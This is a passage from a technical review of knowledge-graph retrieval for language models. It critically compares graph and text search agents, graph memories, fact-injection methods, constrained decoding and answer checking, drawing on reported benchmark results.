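With the same Llama model, Explore-on-Graph scores 17 points higher on CWQ than KG-Reasoner. This is weak evidence that its training method is better, partly because Explore-on-Graph counts an answer as correct if it includes any of the right entities, which may be more lenient. The comparison with GPT-5 is more useful. Given the same subgraphs, GPT-5 scored 74.1% on CWQ, while reinforcement learning raised the Llama model from 70.5% to 86.6%. A small model with the right training can therefore beat a much larger one on this kind of question, although GPT-5 had no training on CWQ and newer models have since overtaken it.

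Backtracking contributes modestly to KG-Reasoner's accuracy. With Qwen3-30B, it raised accuracy from 75.25% to 78.14% on CWQ and from 91.86% to 93.15% on WebQSP. A fixed pipeline modelled on Think-on-Graph scored 67.68% on CWQ, but it apparently had no reinforcement training, so the gap can't be attributed only to KG-Reasoner keeping its search in one stretch of output.

It is also unclear whether the 30B model achieved 78.14% on its own. Wang and Yu say that GPT-4o helped the search program choose entities in their main experiments but not in the others, yet they report the same figure for both. They acknowledge that KG-Reasoner has no specific way of handling missing or false links, so a gap in the graph can still end the search.

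### Text and graphs under the same search agents

A model that can search repeatedly might not need a graph. It could read in one passage that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, then search the text for statins that CYP3A4 metabolises. Fan, Xue and colleagues tested this idea in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (April 2026) with a benchmark called RAGSearch.

They compared plain text retrieval with five methods that organise the text first. Three of these, GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG, appear in earlier sections. The other two are HyperGraphRAG, which uses links that can join more than two entities, and RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries.

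The researchers then varied how the model searched. Search-o1 prompts the model to search whenever it needs information. GraphSearch splits the question into smaller ones and checks the evidence for each. Search-R1, which searches text, and Graph-R1, which searches graphs, learned to search through GRPO. All of them ran on Qwen2.5-7B in the main test. A response counted as correct if it contained the right answer.

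This table gives the results on three multi-hop sets. The first number in each pair is for plain text, and the second is for whichever of the five other methods did best on that set:

| Search method | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 19.00 / 46.70 | 35.53 / 62.56 | 20.99 / 47.95 | 27.23 |
| Search-o1 | 33.76 / 42.75 | 29.64 / 65.56 | 12.62 / 32.44 | 21.58 |
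| GraphSearch | 38.22 / 58.64 | 47.43 / 79.88 | 13.33 / 55.26 | 31.60 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 | 35.76 / 53.42 | 33.56 / 66.25 | 14.42 / 40.82 | 25.58 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated search narrows the gap between text and graphs, but their evidence is thin. They report that the gap fell from 27.23 to 26.59 points, but the second figure is an average of Search-o1, where the gap narrowed, and GraphSearch, where it widened. The trained agents narrowed it by less than two points.

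The results also differ by test set. Every agent narrowed the gap on HotpotQA and widened it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, plain text did worse with repeated search than with a single retrieval. On questions that need only one fact, the gap was small, averaging 0.47 points with one retrieval and between 1 and 5 points with the agents.

The gap persists partly because repeated search also helps graph methods. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) added IRCoT's repeated retrieval to HippoRAG 2, RAPTOR and GraphRAG. All three methods improved on all three multi-hop datasets.

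### Different documents for text and graphs

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the graph methods had a much smaller collection to search, and one that was sure to contain most of what they needed. The text agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. According to an appendix, Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the passages that come with each question in the test sets. For multi-hop questions, these are the passages that contain the answer, along with some distractors.

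The time and money needed to build a graph may be the reason. HippoRAG 2 took 1.19 hours and $2.85 to process a million tokens, and GraphRAG took 1.72 hours and $13.19. English Wikipedia has billions of tokens, so building a graph of all of it would take months at those speeds.

It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in documents. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 had a document hit rate of 79.38% with text and 80.27% with HippoRAG 2, which suggests that the larger collection did little harm. But Fan and colleagues don't define a hit, which may require finding only one of the two passages that a question needs. Until someone repeats the test on one shared collection, we can't tell from its gaps how much the graph itself contributes.

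Comparisons among the five graph and tree methods are fairer, since they all used the same passages. With Search-o1 on HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 scored 42.75%, LinearRAG 35.76%, HyperGraphRAG 33.90%, GraphRAG 32.73% and RAPTOR 29.51%. Plain text scored 33.76%, so GraphRAG and RAPTOR did worse than plain text even with the easier collection.

### Larger models and repeated runs

The advantage of graphs fell from 14.70 to 9.75 points when the trained agents moved from a 3B to a 7B model. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models can partly make up for a missing graph. Their figures for each test set give a less clear picture:

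| Test set | Graph advantage, 3B (points) | Graph advantage, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 19.08 | 15.99 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 26.77 | 24.18 |
| Natural Questions (mostly one fact) | 7.22 | −4.23 |
| PopQA (mostly one fact) | 5.74 | 3.05 |
| Average | 14.70 | 9.75 |

More than half of the fall comes from Natural Questions, where few questions need a graph. On the two multi-hop sets, the average advantage fell only from 22.9 to 20.1 points. With the untrained Search-o1, moving from 7B to 32B barely changed the overall average advantage (7.80 to 7.19 points), and the advantage on MuSiQue grew from 19.82 to 23.42. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so we can't infer much about the best systems from this trend.

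Fan and colleagues also ran some of the agents repeatedly to see how much their scores varied:

| Agent | Test set | Plain text (%) | HippoRAG 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | HotpotQA | 33.65 ± 1.03 | 42.36 ± 0.22 |
| Search-o1 | PopQA | 25.62 ± 0.61 | 27.81 ± 0.36 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 | HotpotQA | 34.82 ± 0.95 | 53.71 ± 0.18 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 | PopQA | 33.15 ± 0.54 | 36.13 ± 0.32 |

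The graph scores varied less in all four comparisons. This is some of the little direct evidence that graphs make results more stable, but it is weak. Fan and colleagues don't give the number of runs, and searching a smaller collection could reduce the variation by itself. The figures also describe only the average score, so an agent could get 42% of questions right on every run but different questions each time.

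### The cost of searching in rounds

Every round adds text to the prompt, so long searches take a lot of computation. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) reduces this computation by splitting the question first. For the drug question, the plan might be "Which enzyme does clarithromycin inhibit?" followed by "Which statin does #1 metabolise?", where #1 stands for the first answer. A separate agent handles each part and passes on only its answer, so the next agent doesn't have to process the whole search.

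GRASP's graph has no relations. It links entities to short statements, and statements to the passages they came from. In May 2026, Jenkins and colleagues compared it with IRCoT running on HippoRAG 2, using Gemini 3 Flash and the same passages for both. Here an answer had to match the reference exactly:

| Test set | GRASP, exact match (%) | IRCoT with HippoRAG 2, exact match (%) | GRASP, tokens (millions) | IRCoT with HippoRAG 2, tokens (millions) |
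|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.5 | 47.8 | 15.89 | 31.49 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.7 | 71.7 | 10.90 | 21.52 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 67.8 | 12.68 | 26.82 |

The token counts cover both building the graph and answering 1,000 questions. GRASP used about half as many tokens in each case and was more accurate on two of the three sets. Both systems use a graph, so this comparison can't show whether a graph is necessary, but it does show that how an agent searches greatly affects the number of tokens used.

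### Graphs that an agent writes

An agent can also add to a graph as it works. *EvoGraph-R1* (2026) uses GRPO to train an agent that edits its graph while searching. More often, the graph serves as a memory of earlier conversations. The agent extracts facts from each one, stores them, retrieves them later and updates them when they change.

Updating requires dates. Zep, a memory system that Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe, stores four dates with each link. Suppose a patient takes clarithromycin from 1 to 8 March, mentions it to an assistant on 2 March, and reports on 10 March that the course has ended:

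| Date | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Valid from | When the fact became true | 1 March |
| Invalid from | When it stopped being true | 8 March |
| Created | When the system recorded it | 2 March |
| Expired | When the system marked it as out of date | 10 March |

With these dates, a program can work out that the patient was no longer taking clarithromycin on 9 March and that the system's record that day still listed the drug as current. An auditor would need both facts to understand a warning the assistant gave that day. ElephantBroker keeps similar dates and records the evidence for each fact. Its developers ran more than 2,200 software tests, which show that the parts work as designed but not that the answers are more accurate than with a text memory.

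Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, ran a controlled comparison in January 2026. Their text memory stored a summary, facts and keywords for each conversation. Their graph memory stored entities, the relations between them, and a written description of each entity. They tested both on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversation histories, and gave the answering model either the original conversations that the memory pointed to or only the stored notes:

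| Models (extraction / answering) | Evidence given | Shorter histories, text / graph (%) | Longer histories, text / graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B / Llama-3.1-8B | Original conversations | 61.4 / 62.0 | 52.6 / 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Llama-3.1-8B | Stored notes | 57.0 / 51.8 | 47.8 / 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o | Original conversations | 76.0 / 89.2 | 63.8 / 75.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o | Stored notes | 75.2 / 69.0 | 62.0 / 59.2 |

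The graph was better for finding the right conversation, especially with the stronger models, but worse as a replacement for it. Hu and colleagues attribute the second result to entity descriptions containing much less text than the notes in the text memory, each of which covers a whole conversation.

The graph's advantage seems to have come more from organising notes by entity than from the relations between entities. In the version used for this comparison, the program matched the question to entity descriptions and went straight to the conversations that mentioned those entities, without following links. Adding a one-hop search made almost no difference. A graph of plain triples, without the descriptions, found the right conversation about as often as the text memory did in the shorter histories and less often in the longer ones.

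Hu and colleagues also used HaluMem, a benchmark that separates wrong answers into hallucinations, which contain false information, and omissions, which lack the information needed. With the GPT models and stored notes, the graph memory gave more correct answers than the text memory (63.2% compared with 56.5%) and fewer omissions (16.2% compared with 27.8%), but more hallucinations (20.6% compared with 15.8%). With Llama-3.1-8B, the graph memory did worse on all three measures.

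Agents that organise their own memory can still make such errors. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), these agents outperformed systems that only retrieved past text, but poor organisation and hallucinations caused most of their wrong answers. A false fact in a memory can also affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Most graph memories have no good way to limit their growth, according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026), so these errors can build up.

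## How retrieved facts enter the model, and when it ignores them

Most systems write the retrieved triples into the prompt as text. A system can also turn the graph into vectors, build it into the model's attention calculation, or block any output that doesn't follow a path in the graph. None of these methods guarantees a correct answer, even when the graph has the right facts.

### Triples as text

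Here is one triple from the drug graph in four formats, with invented codes in the last line:

```
Sentence         Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4.
Table row        clarithromycin | inhibits | CYP3A4
Cypher           (clarithromycin)-[:INHIBITS]->(CYP3A4)
RDF with codes   d:D204  r:R17  d:D981
```

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compared seven formats for subgraphs of about 50 triples, using 125 questions about Wikidata and six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five formats had F1 scores between 0.580 and 0.589, while JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML scored 0.495.

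The five better formats included readable relation names, while JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received". Canedo didn't test any format both with and without names, so syntax may also contribute to the gap. Length doesn't explain it, since N-Triples, one of the better formats, took 2,383 tokens per subgraph, compared with 1,508 for RDF/XML and 644 for plain sentences.

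The format mattered mainly for one-hop questions, where the best and worst formats differed by 0.234. On three-hop questions the difference was 0.036, though scores there were low in every format. Plain sentences seem a sensible default, since they were the cheapest format and about as accurate as any other. Also, about 90% of the triples that models cited from sentences were in the prompt, compared with 80% for Turtle, the most accurate format.

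Canedo found that shuffling the triples in the prompt, rather than listing the answer path's triples together, changed F1 by less than 0.01, even with 200 triples. Individual answers may still have changed, since F1 is an average.

Irrelevant triples did little harm either. Canedo kept the answer path and replaced everything else with facts about an unrelated entity, so about half of the prompt was off topic. F1 rose by 0.003, well within chance. This result may not hold in every field, since irrelevant definitions can hurt answers in mathematics. The test also used labelled facts about real things, which models handle much better than the bare edge lists in ImplicitHop.

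Telling the models to follow connections one hop at a time lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on multi-hop questions. This is a little surprising, since writing out each step should help a model combine facts. Some of these models may already reason before they answer, in which case the instruction would add little.

### Vectors from a graph encoder

A graph encoder is a neural network that turns a subgraph into vectors for the language model to process alongside the question. G-Retriever, one of the systems that couldn't name Justin Bieber's country of birth after a deletion, combines a graph encoder with triples written as text, according to Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*. Pirrò's own system, GRALAN, leaves out the text version of the triples. For the drug question, it would work roughly like this:

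1. A program starts at clarithromycin and collects a subgraph, favouring relations similar to those in the question.
2. A graph neural network gives each node a vector that reflects its neighbours.
3. Another trained network compares the nodes with the words of the question and picks the five most relevant. The system also computes one vector for the whole subgraph.
4. The system places these six vectors before the question. They have the same size as the model's word vectors, so the model can process them as if they were words.
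5. A classifier takes the model's internal vector at the end of the input and picks an entity from the subgraph, ideally simvastatin.

The update in step 2 is a version of the general one for graph neural networks, with separate weights for each type of relation:

```
h′(v) = W0 · h(v) + Σr Σu Wr · h(u) / n(v,r)
```

Here h(v) is node v's current vector, and W0 and Wr are matrices of learned weights. The inner sum covers the neighbours u that relation r links to v, and n(v,r) is the number of those neighbours.

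Training changes the encoder and the classifier but not the language model. GRALAN can't make up a drug, because the classifier chooses only from entities in the subgraph. In its basic form, it always returns the most likely entity, so it can't decline to answer.

Pirrò compares GRALAN with other methods on four sets of multiple-choice questions, all with the language model FLAN-T5-XXL. KAPING, one of the other methods, writes triples into the prompt:

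| Method | OBQA (%) | Riddle (%) | ARC (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76.80 | 61.37 | 68.93 | 56.58 |
| KAPING, triples within two hops | 60.60 | 48.43 | 57.25 | 53.21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.40 | 80.78 | 76.82 | 65.61 |
| GRALAN | 89.87 | 81.03 | 80.56 | 89.65 |

KAPING did worse than the language model alone, so adding triples as text can hurt. GRALAN scored far higher than KAPING, but the gap is not a fair comparison of text with vectors because GRALAN trained on questions from each set. Ordinary fine-tuning is a better comparison. Most of GRALAN's advantage over it comes from PIQA, which covers physical common sense and where GRALAN leads by 24 points. It leads by 3.7 points on ARC and by less than half a point on OBQA and Riddle.

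GRALAN also beat G-Retriever on difficult three-hop questions, by 86.6% to 83.3%, but the test had only 103 questions. Another drawback of vectors for technical work is that an auditor can't easily tell which facts six vectors convey, whereas they can check a list of triples in a prompt.

### Facts inside attention

At each layer, a language model updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. These weights are the model's attention. One way to use a graph is to raise the weights between tokens whose entities are connected. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, do this by adding a bias B to the usual scores:

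```
attention = softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d + B )
```

Q·Kᵀ / √d is the model's ordinary table of scores between tokens, and softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1. The graph bias added to these scores is larger for stronger links and shorter paths, and zero when a token has no entity in the graph. In a passage about clarithromycin and CYP3A4, the bias should make each name's vector draw more on the other.

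Duggal and colleagues tested the bias on 200 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They used flan-t5-small, a model with only 77 million parameters, and kept the retrieved passages the same throughout. Turning the bias on changed none of the 200 answers. Pairs of tokens from the supporting evidence got 2.76 times as much attention as other pairs of entity tokens, whether the bias was on or off.

The trained bias averaged 0.002, while the ordinary scores had a standard deviation of 4.3. Adding 0.002 to a score raises its weight by about 0.2% before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, which is far too little to matter. Multiplying the bias by 1,000 raised weights about sevenfold, changed 122 answers and lowered F1 from 0.188 to 0.157, probably because irrelevant entities also have links in the graph, so the bias raised their weights too.

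The same study tried a second method, which adds vectors for the graph's entities and lets the text tokens attend to them. Training it on 500 questions raised F1 from 0.188 to 0.221. But when Duggal and colleagues trained and tested it with entities from the wrong questions, F1 still rose to 0.213, so most of the gain came from having more parameters to train. With the larger flan-t5-base, correct and mismatched entities both gave an F1 of 0.281, compared with 0.276 without the method.

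These models are tiny by current standards, and the entity labels mostly repeated what was already in the passages. Injecting facts into attention might still work in a large model, or when the graph contains facts that the text lacks. Showing this would require the same two controls, one with the mechanism off and one with the wrong entities.

Duggal and colleagues got much better results by adding a status label to each claim in the prompt. They gave three large models news reports about invented companies, along with a rule that a claim needs support from two independent publishers. The table shows how often the models presented an unconfirmed or retracted claim as fact:

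| Model | Raw reports (%) | Claims with sources (%) | Claims with status labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.0 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | 53.7 | 67.0 | 5.0 |

Reducing the reports to a list of claims and sources made the models perform worse, even though the list contained the same information. The models often counted two outlets with the same owner as independent. A program applied the rule to assign the status labels and removed retracted claims. The test defines correct answers by that same rule, so the near-perfect scores partly result from the test's design. Ownership is also harder to trace in the real world. Still, it seems wise to have a program, not the model, determine which triples are confirmed.

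### Restricting the output to paths in the graph

Constrained decoding acts on the model's output. Let P be the set of permitted paths and y the text written so far. A token t is allowed only if y followed by t is the beginning of at least one path in P. The program changes the model's probabilities accordingly:

```
p′(t | y) = p(t | y) / Z(y)    if t is allowed
p′(t | y) = 0                  if t is not allowed
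```

Z(y) is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program can store P as a tree that branches wherever two paths diverge, which lets it find the allowed tokens quickly.

Suppose P contains every path of up to four hops that starts at clarithromycin in the original drug graph and visits no node twice. To keep the example short, treat each name and relation as one token, and write "metabolises" and "includes" for "metabolised by" and "is a" in reverse:

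| Last thing written | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| clarithromycin | inhibits |
| inhibits | CYP3A4 |
| CYP3A4 | metabolises, or stop |
| metabolises | simvastatin |
| simvastatin | is a, can cause, or stop |
| can cause | myopathy |
| is a | statin |
| statin | includes, or stop |
| includes | pravastatin |

The model can write a path that runs from clarithromycin through CYP3A4, simvastatin and "statin" to pravastatin, even though it can't write "clarithromycin inhibits pravastatin". Every link on this path is true, but together they show only that pravastatin is in the same class as a drug that CYP3A4 metabolises. A model that takes the end of the path as its answer would wrongly say that clarithromycin interacts with pravastatin through the enzyme. The path to myopathy is also allowed, but the answer to the question has to be a statin.

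The rule can also hide the fact that the model gave its output a low probability. Suppose the question is how pravastatin gets into liver cells, and after "pravastatin" the model gives "carried by" a probability of 95% and "is a" 1%. The drug graph has no "carried by" link. If "is a" is the only permitted token, its probability becomes 100%, and the output looks as certain as any other. A developer could add "insufficient evidence" to the permitted outputs, or treat a very low Z(y) as a warning that the graph lacks what the model would otherwise have written.

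Constrained decoding can keep a model's outputs valid without making them correct, as a related task suggests. STAIR, which Duggal and colleagues describe, finds the section of a book that answers a question, and constrained decoding limits its output to titles in the table of contents. Only 0.05% of its outputs were invalid, but its first choice was the right section 82.6% of the time.

### Wrong answers with the right facts in the prompt

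In December 2025, Li, Han and colleagues published *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, which examined internal signs that a model was about to misuse its evidence. They used one-hop questions about films from the MetaQA dataset. Each prompt contained up to 20 triples, always including those that link the question to the correct answer, but Llama-2-7B still got some questions wrong. The researchers labelled an answer a hallucination if its F1 score against the reference was below 0.3, so the label identifies wrong answers but doesn't directly test whether the triples support them.

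Their first measure, path reliance, is the attention on the shortest path to the answer minus the attention on everything else, averaged over the answer's tokens and all parts of the model. If 86% of attention goes to the path and 14% elsewhere, path reliance is 0.72, close to the median they found. The second measure, semantic alignment, is the similarity between the model's internal vector for each answer token and its closest match among the vectors for the path's triples and their neighbours, averaged over the answer.

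They split 5,000 answers at the median of each measure:

| Path reliance | Semantic alignment | Hallucinated answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 |
| High | High | 9.5 |
| High | Low | 10.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 |

Hallucinations were more common when alignment was low. Li and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their other claim, that models hallucinate when they concentrate too much on the shortest path. The path received about 88% of attention in the high-reliance group and 85% in the low-reliance group, a tiny difference. When alignment was low, greater reliance on the path was actually associated with fewer hallucinations. The path also contains the answer to a one-hop question, so there is good reason for a model to concentrate on it.

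The researchers then trained a hallucination detector on these two measures and some surface features, such as the answer's length and number of commas. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. Without the surface features, it reached 0.66 and 0.67, so the form of the answer accounted for much of its success. For Llama, the detector caught 52% of hallucinations, and 56% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations.

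A live system couldn't use this detector as it stands. Li and colleagues found the shortest paths by using the correct answers, which a live system doesn't have.

### When the graph contradicts the model's memory

Earlier research disagrees about whether models favor retrieved text or their memory from training. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some studies in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they followed the retrieved text. According to *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), larger models often default to memory, though this depends on how coherent and reliable the supplied text seems. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on two-hop questions that change one link in a graph, some models ignored the change and others followed the context too closely to make proper use of what they knew.

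The clearest recent test on graphs is GRACE, a benchmark from October 2026. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) asked models the same 675 questions with four versions of each subgraph. One version was correct, one lacked a link on the path to the answer, one led to a wrong answer, and one contained both the right and the wrong links. They prompted the models, with reasoning mode off, to consider both their own knowledge and the graph and to trust neither automatically.

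The next table covers only questions that each model answered correctly with no graph at all:

| Model | Subgraph | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Link missing | 66.2 | 2.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Wrong answer | 8.2 | 72.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Link missing | 68.3 | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answer | 12.0 | 19.9 | 68.2 |

Both models could answer these questions from memory, but they failed on about a third of them when a link was missing. When a link was wrong, Qwen usually repeated it and Llama usually abstained. Even with the right subgraph, Llama was correct on only 81.1% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory.

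Qwen did no better when the wrong links were implausible. The program that created the wrong links used "George Washington" as the answer in 101 of them, and Qwen did slightly worse on these than on the rest. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, the model identified that George Washington was not one of the musician Fela Kuti's children, so reasoning may help it catch such errors.

Across all 675 questions, Pham Van and Tran scored each model by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero:

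| Subgraph | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Link missing | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| Right and wrong links together | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| Wrong answer only | −63.9 | −19.1 |

A wrong link did far less damage when the correct link was still present. This is a reason to keep conflicting claims in a graph until someone has checked them, since overwriting one may remove the correct answer.

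### Unrelated facts and strict instructions

Canedo tested a different kind of bad evidence by giving the models the subgraph for another question. Some prompts said to answer "using only the provided facts", while others let the models use their own knowledge too:

| Facts in the prompt | Provided facts only (F1) | Own knowledge allowed (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
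| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The near-zero scores in the first column mostly come from models declining to answer, which F1 counts as zero. The two scores for the right subgraph aren't comparable, because the scoring program handled the two answer formats differently.

The models varied a lot when they could use their own knowledge. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with an unrelated subgraph and 0.334 with no facts, so the subgraph apparently did no harm. GPT-5 Mini's score also didn't drop much with the unrelated subgraph, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell to 0.027. The prompt without facts was worded slightly differently, which may account for small differences but is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Haiku's.

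These results don't show that stronger models are better at rejecting bad evidence. GPT-5 Mini performed well despite being a smaller model, and on GRACE the larger of the two models repeated more errors. An unrelated subgraph is also much easier to recognise than a false triple about the right entity. All of these models are well behind the current best models, which may behave differently.

Canedo's results also show that unequal prompts can distort a comparison. In an early version of the study, the models with a graph had to use only the provided facts, while the models without one could answer from memory. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and 0.338 on four-hop questions. With the same instruction in both conditions, it raised F1 by 0.268 on three-hop questions and 0.147 on four-hop questions, though the four-hop gain is uncertain because there were only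 12 such questions.

### Deciding which source to trust

No fixed rule is best for every graph. If a share π of the graph's answers is right, a rule's average score is

```
S(π) = π · S(right) + (1 − π) · S(wrong)
```

With the ordinary GRACE prompt, Qwen scores 70.5 when the graph is right and −63.9 when it is wrong. With Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's memory, it scores 40.1 and −8.4. The two methods score the same on average when π, the share of the graph's answers that are right, is about 0.65. Above that, the ordinary prompt scores higher for this model and these questions.

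It would be better to decide case by case, but disagreement alone doesn't reveal which source is wrong. AdaCAD, a decoding method, compares the model's next-token scores with and without the graph and combines them like this:

```
(1 + α) · score with graph − α · score without graph
```

AdaCAD sets α higher when the model's predictions with and without the graph's facts differ more, which pushes the output towards the graph. When the graph was wrong, α averaged 0.345 on questions that Llama could answer from memory and 0.343 on questions that it got wrong, so α did not indicate whether the model's memory was right. On the questions that Llama could answer, AdaCAD with a wrong graph raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7%. When the graph was right, AdaCAD raised the share of correct answers from 81.1% to 92.8%.

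Pham Van and Tran built a system that gathers evidence about the model's memory separately. It asks the model six times to write down relevant facts that it knows, and a small trained network estimates how likely each fact is to be true, partly from how often it comes up. A second trained program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The user supplies π, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the graph:

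```
new odds = old odds × [ π / (1 − π) ] / [ π0 / (1 − π0) ]
```

π0 is the share of subgraphs in the training data that were correct, which was 0.25. Suppose the program gives the graph's answer a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5. If the user sets π to 0.9, the odds become 40.5 and the probability rises to 98%. If π is 0.1, the odds become 0.5 and the probability falls to 33%. The system answers only when its best candidate is above 50%, so at 33% it would give another candidate or abstain.

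With π at 0.25, this raised Qwen's overall score on GRACE from 22.6 to 45.3 and Llama's from 27.5 to 35.0. Of the questions Qwen could answer from memory, it answered 67.0% correctly despite a wrong link, up from 8.2%. But its score with the right subgraph fell from 70.5 to 64.3.

The system depends on the model having accurate knowledge of the subject. On 1,000 yes/no questions about housing law, Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt. Pham Van and Tran recommend setting π to 0.9 or higher for clinical guidance, regulations and other sources that are usually newer than the model's memory. At that setting, the system will also repeat most of the source's errors.

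## Checking a written answer against the graph

A system can let the model answer freely and then check the answer against the graph. This needs no access to the model's internals, and it covers claims from the model's memory as well as claims from the prompt.

### The procedure

A program splits the answer into claims, turns each claim into a triple, and matches the names in it to nodes in the graph. It then looks for the same triple or a conflicting one, and the system accepts, corrects or withholds the claim.

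Here are two answers to the question of which statin interacts with clarithromycin, and through which enzyme. The right one is "Simvastatin. Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, which metabolises it." The wrong one is the same except that it names pravastatin. The table checks both against the original five-triple drug graph:

| Answer | Claim | In the graph? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | simvastatin is a statin | Yes | Accept |
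| Right | clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 | Yes | Accept |
| Right | simvastatin metabolised by CYP3A4 | Yes | Accept |
| Wrong | pravastatin is a statin | Yes | Accept |
| Wrong | clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 | Yes | Accept |
| Wrong | pravastatin metabolised by CYP3A4 | No match and no conflict | Withhold |

The last claim is false, but nothing in the graph contradicts it, since one enzyme can metabolise both drugs. To call it false, the program would need a stored negative, such as "not significantly metabolised by", or a guarantee that the graph lists every drug the enzyme metabolises. Conflicts are easier to find when a relation has only one value. If the graph gives 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, any other year is wrong.

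Like constrained decoding, checking claims one at a time can miss a bad inference from true links, so the program also has to test the conclusion.

### Missing facts and false facts

A strict checker makes the closed-world assumption and rejects every claim that the graph doesn't contain, while a cautious one rejects only claims that the graph contradicts.

These invented counts illustrate the difference. A model makes 1,000 claims, 900 true and 100 false. The graph has no false triples, and the program matches every name correctly. A complete graph would contradict 60 of the false claims and contain nothing about the other 40. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the checker rejects.

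| Coverage | True claims rejected, strict | Precision, strict (%) | Recall, strict (%) | Precision, cautious (%) | Recall, cautious (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 95% | 45 | 69 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| 90% | 90 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 80% | 180 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| 50% | 450 | 18 | 100 | 100 | 30 |

At 90% coverage, the strict checker rejects every false claim, but almost half of the claims it rejects are true. Recall alone would not reveal this problem. The cautious checker rejects no true claims in this example, but it lets 46 of the 100 false ones through.

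The strict checker's precision falls when the model makes fewer false claims. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the checker's precision at 90% coverage would be 17%, because it would reject 98 true claims along with the 20 false ones.

### The first checkers and correctors

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, introduced KGR, which checks a draft against Wikidata and has the model rewrite it. One question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. ChatGPT's draft put his death in Moscow and answered "Central Federal District". KGR's first round corrected the city to Rome, which left Rome as the capital of the Central Federal District in the draft. The second round corrected the region to Lazio. Rome isn't in the question, so KGR could look up its region only after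 correcting the city.

On HotpotQA, KGR raised ChatGPT's exact-match score to 32.7%, from 24.5% with written-out reasoning alone. On Mintaka, another set of complex questions, both methods scored 53.1%. Across these two sets and two models, KGR also scored 5 to 12 points higher than a version that put the graph's facts in the prompt before the model answered. But each score comes from only about 50 questions, so one question is worth about two points. Both models are also now very old.

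Most of KGR's failures came from choosing the wrong entities to look up or the wrong facts about them. Comparing a claim with the right fact was easier. In a separate test, only 45% of the entities the language model chose were right, and it found 60% of those it needed.

GraphEval also turns an answer into triples, but checks them against a supplied text instead of a stored graph, so it detects unfaithful answers and not factual errors. Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, had Claude 2 extract the triples from summaries of news articles. A smaller model then estimated whether the article supported each triple, and one failed triple was enough to flag the whole summary. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones:

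| Checking model | SummEval, alone / with GraphEval (%) | QAGS-C, alone / with GraphEval (%) | QAGS-X, alone / with GraphEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 / 71.5 | 63.5 / 72.2 | 75.5 / 75.2 |
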